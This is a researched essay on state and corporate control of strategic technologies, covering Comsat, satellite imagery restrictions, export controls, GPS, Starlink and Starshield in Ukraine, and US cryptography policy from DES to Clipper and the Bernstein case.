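In the mid-1950s John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable could carry 36 and cost $30–50 million. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, Pierce wondered whether a satellite would be worth a billion dollars.

AT&T applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1960 to launch an experimental satellite, and hoped to start a commercial service soon afterwards. The application surprised the government, which had no policy on private satellites. The FCC approved the experiment in January 1961, with AT&T to pay for it.

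AT&T still had to get a rocket from NASA, the government's space agency. In July 1961 NASA agreed to launch AT&T's satellite, Telstar, for $3.5 million per launch, according to Pierce's recollections in SMECC's *Telstar, A History* (EBSCO says $3 million). NASA also obtained a worldwide licence to use any satellite inventions that came out of the work, and the right to license them to anyone else, so AT&T was paying for research that its competitors might use. NASA was also funding two of those competitors, RCA and Hughes Aircraft, to build their own experimental satellites.

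By July 1962 AT&T had invested more than $50 million in the Telstar project. The satellite went into orbit on 10 July and soon relayed live television across the Atlantic. On 11 July, Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on the Telstar Communications Satellite*, called it an outstanding example of cooperation between government and business. But his administration did not intend to leave the satellite communications business to AT&T. He had already sent Congress a bill to govern it, with a letter dated 7 February 1962.

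### Congress gives the business to Comsat

AT&T was the largest American telecommunications carrier and the only one that handled international telephone calls. NASA thought that without government action "commercial satellite utilization would very likely become AT&T utilization" (quoted in Space.com's *Telstar*). Critics also objected that taxpayers had paid for the rockets, and that a company with large investments in undersea cables might be slow to make them obsolete.

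AT&T also had a reasonable case. It had spent its own money before anyone knew whether the satellite would work, had some of the best engineers in the field, and was already arranging ground stations with its European cable partners.

Nicholas Katzenbach, who was a Justice Department official during the debate, described the competing plans for owning the satellite system in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985). The FCC wanted the telecommunications carriers to own it jointly, while Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership. Kennedy's bill was a compromise that would create a private company owned by both the carriers and ordinary investors.

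Ten Democratic senators thought this still gave AT&T too much. They included Kefauver and Wayne Morse, who helped lead a filibuster, an attempt to block the bill by talking indefinitely. Bernard Fensterwald, who worked for Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, remembered monopoly as the major issue (COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985)). The Texas Observer (1962) called the plan the "biggest giveaway in American history". On 14 August the Senate voted to cut off debate, the first time it had done so on any bill since 1927.

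The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a profit-making company that was expressly not a government agency. Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares for FCC-approved carriers. Anyone could buy the rest, but no outside investor could hold more than 10% of the voting stock.

Comsat had fifteen directors. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all the carriers' seats by itself.

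Comsat's other directors could easily outvote the three appointed by the president, but the government had stronger powers outside the boardroom. The FCC approved the satellites' technical characteristics and most new share issues and borrowing, and it had to ensure that every authorized carrier could use the system on fair terms. If the secretary of state judged that service to a foreign country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it. The president supervised Comsat's relations with foreign governments. The government could also build separate satellites for its own needs.

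AT&T became Comsat's largest shareholder, with about 29% of the stock, but it did not control the company's choice of technology. AT&T and RCA jointly offered Comsat a system that would have needed dozens of satellites in medium orbits. Comsat instead chose a Hughes satellite that would stay above one point on the equator, and launched the first one, Early Bird, in April 1965. Whalen estimates that Early Bird provided almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at almost a tenth of the price.

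That is good evidence that separating the satellite business from AT&T mattered, since AT&T would probably have used its own design, but weaker evidence that Comsat was the best alternative. Congress had prevented an AT&T monopoly by giving Comsat a privileged position, and no private competitor entered the international market until the 1980s. By the late 1990s a US Senate committee thought the special ownership rules were holding Comsat back by limiting its access to capital. Congress repealed them in 2000, and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat that year.

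### Who may photograph the Earth from space

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, a thesis on how states, firms and researchers deal with one another over strategic technologies, Leung (2019) dates the commercial phase of American aerospace from 1992, when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act. The act made it practical for private companies to operate imaging satellites and sell the pictures. An operator needed a licence from the Commerce Department, had to run its system in a way that protected national security, and had to offer any country's government the unprocessed images of its own territory on reasonable terms.

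The Clinton administration spelled out the main security condition in 1994. The government could order a company to stop collecting or distributing images of an area when national security, international obligations or foreign policy required it. This power became known as "shutter control".

Since 1999 a Colorado company, Space Imaging, had operated Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across. When the American bombing of Afghanistan began in October 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country instead of issuing a shutter control order. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month, and the arrangement lasted around two months. Critics called it "checkbook shutter control".

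Buying the images had a legal advantage for the government. News organizations wanted independent pictures of the bombing and could have challenged an order under the First Amendment, while a purchase needed only Space Imaging's agreement. The company had a real say in the arrangement and was paid, but the public and the press got no more access than they would have had under an order.

American restrictions became less useful as foreign companies began to sell similar pictures, and the Commerce Department rewrote its licensing rules in 2020 to reflect this. The new rules sort satellite systems by the competition they face:

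- If companies outside US licensing already sell comparable images, the licence carries few conditions and no shutter-control clause.
- If only other US-licensed companies sell them, the operator must obey temporary orders to limit collection or distribution.
- If nobody else sells them, the government can add special conditions, usually for no more than three years.

A company can thus gain more control over its product when a foreign rival catches up.

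The government can also cut off images that it has bought and shared. In March 2025, while the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukrainian access to a US government portal for commercial satellite pictures. Maxar, an American satellite company, supplied many of the images and ran the portal. It said that each government customer decided how to share the data it had bought. The United States restored intelligence sharing within days, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Maxar still owned its satellites and could sell to other customers, but it had no say over whether the US government passed its images on to Ukraine. (Ukraine's forces also relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose coverage the company itself could restrict.)

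A year later the government asked companies to withhold images from their own customers. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company, delayed its images of the region, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days (The American Bazaar, 2026). On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely at the government's request (Shakil, 2026). The restriction covered images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended.

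Planet said in an email quoted by The Free Press Journal that the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". Planet moved to what it called a "managed access model" rather than stopping all sales. Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), another large American provider, told Gohd in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that it had also restricted images of parts of the Middle East, but not because of a specific government request.

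It is hard to say how free Planet was to refuse. The government licensed its satellites and was also an important customer, so a refusal could have hurt its business even if no official threatened anything. The government also gained by asking rather than ordering, because a request could reach companies whose licences had no shutter-control clause and left news organizations with less of a government decision to challenge in court. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how reporters lost a way to check what had happened on the ground.

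### Satellites on the munitions list

American manufacturers needed export licences to sell the satellites themselves abroad. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, which controls weapons exports, to the Commerce Department, which gives more weight to trade. (It made a similar change for most encryption software that year.) After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures. In the scandal that followed, congressional investigators concluded that this help had given China knowledge it could use to improve its missiles.

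Congress put commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999. Manufacturers then needed State Department approval to export satellites and many of their components, and often to let their engineers discuss technical details with foreign customers. The rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China.

The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008, according to one widely repeated estimate. Other estimates, based on revenue, show a fall from a little under two-thirds to around 40%. The figures differ partly because some include satellites that governments bought from their own national suppliers, under contracts that foreign firms had little chance of winning.

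Industry groups blamed the export rules. Buyers complained of long and unpredictable waits for licences. The European manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business is now part of Thales Alenia Space, marketed a satellite with no American parts that needed an export licence. Chinese operators bought several and launched them on Chinese rockets. Because of the restrictions, American companies lost those sales, but China still obtained the satellites.

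However, some of the decline probably had other causes. The telecommunications crash of 2001 reduced orders everywhere, European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support, and several American satellites had technical failures. Customers worldwide ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares considerably. The European satellites built without controlled American parts are the clearest evidence that the export rules did some damage, but we can't tell from them how much of the decline the rules caused.

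American manufacturers lobbied for more than a decade to have the controls relaxed. Congress eventually accepted that the controls were too broad, and in January 2013 it gave the president power to relax them. Most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014, but exports to China remained effectively prohibited.

### GPS and Galileo

The US government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS). Private contractors build the satellites, but the Defense Department specified the system and the military operates it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, President Reagan promised to make GPS available to civilians. The military then deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver's reported position could be wrong by up to 100 metres.

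Companies that made civilian receivers had no control over the signal, but they found ways to correct for its errors. One was to put a receiver at a known location, measure the error there and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, correcting an error that another part of the government had introduced. During the Gulf War of 1991, the military was short of receivers, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and temporarily turned the error off. President Clinton ended it permanently in May 2000.

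European governments had meanwhile begun planning their own system, Galileo. They did not want aircraft, shipping and telephone networks to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or withdraw, and they wanted their companies to have a larger part in the satellite navigation business. Clinton's decision did not end their worry about dependence, because a later president could reverse it.

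The United States objected to Galileo because its planned signals would have overlapped with a new American military signal. US forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without jamming their own system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers about this in a letter. European governments approved the development money anyway in March 2002, and in 2004 the two sides agreed on frequencies that kept the signals apart.

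The European Union hoped that private companies would pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo, its satellite navigation system, and earn the money back from users. The companies were reluctant to take that risk when GPS was free, and negotiations collapsed in 2007. The European Union paid for the satellites itself, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Most new smartphones now use both GPS and Galileo.

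## Starlink in Ukraine: a company decides where its service works

Ukraine's army uses SpaceX's Starlink service to guide drones and pass orders, and hospitals and schools use it too. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, switched it on over Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, after a cyberattack had crippled the satellite network Ukraine had been using. Ukraine has since received more than 50,000 terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites, according to Euronews' *SpaceX и Минобороны Украины блокируют доступ России к Starlink* (2026).

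### Control after the sale

A customer owns the terminal, but it works only when SpaceX's satellites connect to it, and SpaceX chooses which terminals to serve. The network has to track each terminal's location and account, so SpaceX can refuse service beyond a line on a map (geofencing). It can also block individual accounts, or every account that is not on an approved list. And it can cut off terminals that move faster than a set speed, which disconnects a fast drone but not a dish in a trench.

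SpaceX can immediately cut off a Starlink customer it falls out with. Iran, by contrast, kept its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after its 1979 revolution, using whatever spare parts it could find.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats, steered over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* recounts. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing.

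Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk refused their request to turn it on because he thought the attack would cause a major war. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, wrote in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that Musk had "already disabled" the coverage before the attack began. Musk and the Post differ on whether coverage near Crimea had ever been on, but they agree that it was off when the attack began.

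Isaacson told Fox News that he had only been wrong about when Musk made the decision, and that "it's the same point" (*'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike*). Musk did make the decision, but cutting a connection in the middle of an attack is more drastic than refusing to extend it, and it could have shown Ukrainian commanders that no Starlink link was safe to use. Musk later said that US sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn it on.

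The accusation about Kherson is more serious. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) cites three people familiar with the order, who said he told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake. SpaceX staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, surveillance drones lost their connections, artillery units struggled to find targets, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

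SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Ukrainian officials confirmed that service had failed near the front, but this does not prove that Musk ordered the outage. Troops who advanced beyond the covered area would have lost their connections without a new order. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff deactivated terminals, which comes from unnamed sources.

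Musk's refusal to enable the Crimea attack is well established, since he has acknowledged it himself. The Kherson order is plausible but disputed.

### The Pentagon becomes the customer

At first SpaceX, private donors and several governments shared the cost of Ukraine's service. In October 2022 Musk complained that SpaceX could not pay its part indefinitely, then said it would keep paying anyway. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX gave up any of its power to limit coverage. But as a paying customer, the US government could now demand terms in advance, whereas Ukraine had appealed to Musk in the middle of an operation.

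The US government gained more control through Starshield, a version of the service that SpaceX built for military and intelligence customers. Ukraine's army began moving its communications and drone control to Starshield in December 2024. The United States agreed partly because the move gave the Pentagon more control over how Ukraine used the system, according to Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield, în ciuda limitărilor de viteză*. In 2022 Ukraine had taken its request about Crimea to Musk. Its defence ministry has since sought American approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

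However, Starshield still depends technically on SpaceX. It has a few hundred satellites of its own, which pass data by laser to about 11,000 commercial Starlink satellites, as ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* explains. The Pentagon may have the right to decide who uses Starshield and how, but it relies on SpaceX's commercial network to carry out those decisions.

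### Trump and Musk threaten each other

In June 2025 President Trump and Musk, who had recently left a government post, quarrelled in public. Trump wrote on 5 June that the easiest way to save federal money would be to end Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon was the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, so without it NASA would have had to rely on Russia to transport them. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

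The White House had the Defense Department and NASA gather details of their SpaceX contracts so it could retaliate if it chose to, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. SpaceX held about $22 billion in federal contracts. On 9 June the General Services Administration, which manages government purchasing, asked the agencies for "scorecards" showing each contract's value and whether another company could do the work (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025)).

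The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had concluded the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts. The government has not published the review, so this account comes from the newspaper's sources. The finding is believable because no other company could launch as many satellites or quickly take over the transport of astronauts.

The government still had some leverage through future business. Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defence system. SpaceX also had good reason not to carry out Musk's threat to retire Dragon, since it would have lost a major customer.

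### Blocking Russian terminals

SpaceX does not sell Starlink to Russia, and US sanctions forbid its use there, but Russian forces bought terminals on the black market and eventually mounted them on attack drones. Operators could then steer the drones deep into Ukraine with little interference from jamming. One model reportedly has a range of 500 kilometres.

Geofencing could not block Russian forces without also cutting off Ukrainian ones, because both armies used Starlink in the same places. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist instead. Ukraine verified and registered terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who claimed that Russian command had collapsed. Russian military bloggers admitted disruption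 but said that backup radios still worked. Some Ukrainian troops also lost service, including those at two positions under an officer named Tetiana Chornovol.

Here SpaceX used its control at the Ukrainian government's request and let it decide which users qualified. The whitelist also gave both a more precise record of the terminals Ukraine's defence depended on.

### Who slowed Starshield in October 2026?

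On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drone operators found their Starshield connections dropping out. They had received no warning, and several missions failed (Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026)). The terminals now worked only at speeds up to about 160 kilometres per hour, too slow for some attack drones and for the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones.

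Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and many Ukrainians assumed the limit was connected. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* reports that Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range strikes on refineries. The limit therefore would not have directly stopped those attacks, but it could still have served as general pressure on Kyiv.

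Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders had received a message to slow the service (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). The officials did not say who had made the decision. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Trump said he had not done it and did not think Musk had either.

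A few days later, sources told CBS News that Musk had decided to impose the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). The Wall Street Journal also reported that he had ordered the slowdown. Some of its sources said that Musk had discussed the matter with Trump beforehand, while some US officials insisted that he had acted alone, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted*.

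Service returned to normal by 24 October. That day Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled commercial Starlink, saying that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using it for "offensive drone strikes". He still denied responsibility for Starshield. A Ukrainian presidential adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine already stopped working at 70 to 90 kilometres per hour, too slow for medium-range or deep strikes, as The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026) relays. (A source in Ukraine's armed forces had earlier put their limit at 160.)

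Trump said he had told Musk to "put it back". If he meant Starshield, his remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government controlled it, since Trump could have ordered the Pentagon to restore the service. But he may have meant commercial Starlink. The public evidence does not establish who gave the order.

The confusion returned in November, when Ukraine reported a new speed limit of 161 kilometres per hour over Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX told the news site Axios that the report was false and nothing had changed (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*). A Ukrainian official said the share of missions affected had risen from 10% to 100% in three days (Fakti.bg's *Critical Problem for the Ukrainian Army*).

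### A private veto, or a supplier's refusal

Musk's defenders can say that SpaceX sold an internet connection and never agreed to guide weapons. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in February 2023 that the company had not intended Starlink for offensive use and had taken steps to limit its use for drones. SpaceX also has to consider that Russia might attack satellites that guide strikes on its forces. Musk was not obviously defying American policy when he refused to help with the Crimea attack, since in 2022 the Biden administration was also withholding long-range missiles from Ukraine, partly for fear of escalation.

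Elon Musk's critics object that one businessman decided how far an army could attack, based on his own prediction of how Russia would respond. Voters could not remove him, and Ukraine had no way to appeal his decision and no comparable service to switch to.

The Crimea decision looks more like a supplier's refusal, since SpaceX was not providing service there when the attack began. The reported Kherson order, if Musk gave it, would be much closer to a veto, because soldiers were already relying on the connection in battle. Musk's terms-of-service argument is weaker in 2026 than it would have been in 2022, because Ukraine had been using Starlink to fly drones for years, and suddenly enforcing a neglected rule during a battle can do as much damage as inventing a new one.

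If the White House ordered the Starshield limit, the government was using its control over a service it had bought, much as it did when it cut Ukraine off from commercial satellite images in 2025. Soldiers at the front would have been no better off than if Musk had decided alone.

### Dependence on one supplier

"Were Starlink to be turned off, the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately," Musk wrote on 24 October. He added that this was a statement of fact and not a threat. Even without a threat, a customer this dependent has to consider its supplier's wishes. The US government also depends on SpaceX, as the 2025 contract review indicated, but it can fund competitors and has legal powers over the company that Ukraine lacks. Pentagon officials have raised a similar worry about AI, arguing in their dispute with Anthropic that a supplier could disable software in wartime.

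A contract that specifies permitted uses and requires notice of changes would help, but only if the customer can tell who made a change and enforce the terms. A second supplier would give Ukraine more protection. Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites, but neither is likely to replace a network of 11,000 satellites soon. Denys Sienik, a senior Ukrainian diplomat in Washington, said in November that neither the White House, the Pentagon nor SpaceX had explained the October restrictions to Kyiv's satisfaction. He also said Ukraine wanted to start negotiating a new Starshield contract because the current one expires in mid-2027.

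## Cryptography: export controls and key escrow that did not last

A cipher is a mathematical procedure, and anyone who learns it can write a program to carry it out. Its inventor therefore cannot cut off users the way SpaceX can disconnect a terminal it has sold, and governments also find ciphers hard to control. The United States tried for about 25 years, first by discouraging researchers from publishing and later by restricting what companies could export, but it had abandoned most of the effort by 2000.

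### Cryptography leaves the NSA

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on cryptography. A small commercial market existed, but the best techniques were classified and used mostly by soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

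The government helped to open the field. In 1975 its standards bureau proposed a cipher for unclassified federal data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it also recommended to businesses. IBM had developed the cipher, and the NSA had suggested changes. The key shrank from 128 bits to 56, which made it far easier to find by trial and error. Critics also suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness, but they seem to have been wrong, and some of the NSA's changes strengthened DES against a method of attack that few outsiders knew at the time. The government adopted the standard in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

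In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. In older ciphers, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people must share it before they can exchange encrypted messages. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

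Researchers at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found the same idea a few years earlier, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. Diffie and Hellman had no access to classified work, so the NSA could not bind them to secrecy in the same way.

### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium with several papers on the new cryptographic methods when it received a letter warning that it and the speakers could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA.

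The IEEE went ahead. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

The government issued official secrecy orders in 1978. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied in October 1977 to patent an encryption device. Six months after he applied, the Patent Office told him that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It gave no reason or end date and did not tell him how to appeal.

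Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that several companies had already shown interest in it. Inman requested the order because he chose to "err on the side of national security", according to a declassified NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The inventors protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

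The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent RSA, the first widely used public-key system. He thought publishing their results would harm national security and suggested they ask the NSA for support instead, which would have let the agency review the work for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography. Adleman got his grant from the foundation, with a clause that could delay sensitive results for 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that clause and negotiated a different one.

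Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the government wanted the same "born secret" rule for cryptography that it had for atomic data. A nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

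In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would explain any objections as far as it could. Any disagreement would lead to a review of the paper by a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

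His fear did not come true. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had still asked for only a few changes and that the scheme seemed to have done research no lasting harm. The scheme worked partly because it required little of anyone and because the field was tiny, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other and fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein doubted that many other sciences could copy it. The NSA was not entirely satisfied, since a "blockbuster" paper could still slip through.

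### What a 40-bit limit meant

The government had much more power over products than over papers. It treated cryptography as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department, which relied heavily on the NSA's advice. Companies wanted the Commerce Department to handle their products instead, and the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) shows why. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on very general grounds and could ignore what foreign competitors were selling, and no court could review its decisions. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere, and defend its decisions in court if challenged.

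In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's export control list if they used approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit cipher has 2^40 keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit cipher has 65,536 (2^16) times as many keys as a 40-bit cipher, and a 128-bit cipher has 2^88 times as many. Someone who tries keys one by one will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them.

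Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated the cost of such a search in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. A card costing about $400 could test 30 million keys a second. The times below follow from that speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Multiple of 40-bit | Average search with one $400 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 | 5 hours |
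| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 65,536 | 38 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^23 years |

A 40-bit key therefore offered almost no protection against anyone who wanted to read a particular message. Two French students had recently broken one in a few days, using idle computers at their school. Even 56-bit keys were becoming weak against a rich opponent, who could find a 56-bit DES key in about three hours with $300,000 worth of custom chips. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. They also pointed out that strong encryption needed little more computing than weak encryption, so sellers saved almost nothing by using short keys.

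Even encryption within the 40-bit limit made the NSA's work harder. An agency that scans a large share of the world's messages has to decide in a fraction of a second whether to keep each one, and Diffie and Landau argue that even weak encryption would have made this very difficult if enough people had used it.

American customers could legally buy ciphers of any strength, but many got the export version anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and it would tell foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Security also works best when engineers design it into a product from the start, which made it hard to add strong encryption later for Americans only. (In June 2026 a US export order on AI models reached home users more directly,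 because the developer withdrew the models worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe.)

Some companies negotiated with the government. In 1996 Lotus, the maker of the Notes e-mail system, got permission to export a version with 64-bit keys. The program encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could read them, which left the agency with 40 bits to find, while anyone else had to find all 64. Some Swedish officials who used Notes learned about this from the press a year later.

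### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls with DES. Small firms already sold such equipment, but AT&T could put it in ordinary offices and homes. The government worried that police with a lawful wiretap would hear only noise.

The government's answer was key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a chip called Clipper that encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and decrypt the calls. For callers who trusted the government, Skipjack's 80-bit keys offered much better protection than DES. Companies could also export Clipper.

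The case for Clipper was reasonable. Courts had long allowed police to tap telephones under a warrant, and officials said they wanted to keep this power, not extend it. Civil liberties groups replied that nobody could be sure how a later government would use the stored keys, and industry did not want to sell a product designed to let the government listen in. When the standards agency asked for written comments, nearly all opposed the plan. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard.

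Because the standard was voluntary, Clipper's success depended on customers choosing it, and very few did. They could buy other products that gave no agency a key. Foreign companies had even less reason to want a telephone the US government could tap. The cipher was secret, so outside experts could not freely examine it, and it required a special chip, which added cost when most encryption was moving into software. A researcher found a flaw in the design in 1994, but most of the opposition had formed by then.

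Clipper would not have helped the police much unless criminals used it, and they could buy other encryption instead. Only a ban on the alternatives could have prevented that, and the government never seriously tried to get one through Congress.

AT&T put the chip in its telephone. The standard was voluntary, but the company was less free to refuse it than its customers were, because the government was an important buyer of secure telephones and also controlled exports.

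The administration kept trying to make escrow attractive. In 1995 it offered easier export licences for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved body held copies. The following year, a panel of sixteen experts that the National Research Council had assembled at Congress's request undermined the policy. It concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Many critics had expected the panel to side with the administration because it included so many former officials, and thirteen members had received security clearances.

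### PGP and the code-as-speech cases

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt their e-mail on ordinary personal computers with public-key cryptography. Copies soon appeared on the Internet and spread abroad.

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for possibly exporting munitions without a license, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, prosecuting him could not have taken the program out of circulation. According to *Slouching towards crypto*, the FBI director complained to Congress in a classified 1995 briefing that the bureau lacked the technology to break encryption with long keys.

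Zimmermann's supporters also found a way around the export rules. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text programmers write and read, as a book. The government controlled the export of source code on a disk or a website but did not claim the power to stop a printed book. Volunteers in Europe scanned the exported pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein challenged this distinction in court. He had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it online without asking for a licence. A federal district court ruled in his favour, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limits and allowed no proper judicial review.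 It therefore held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs.

The holding was narrow. The judges said they were not treating all software as speech, and the ruling did not protect programs in the form that a computer runs. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules.

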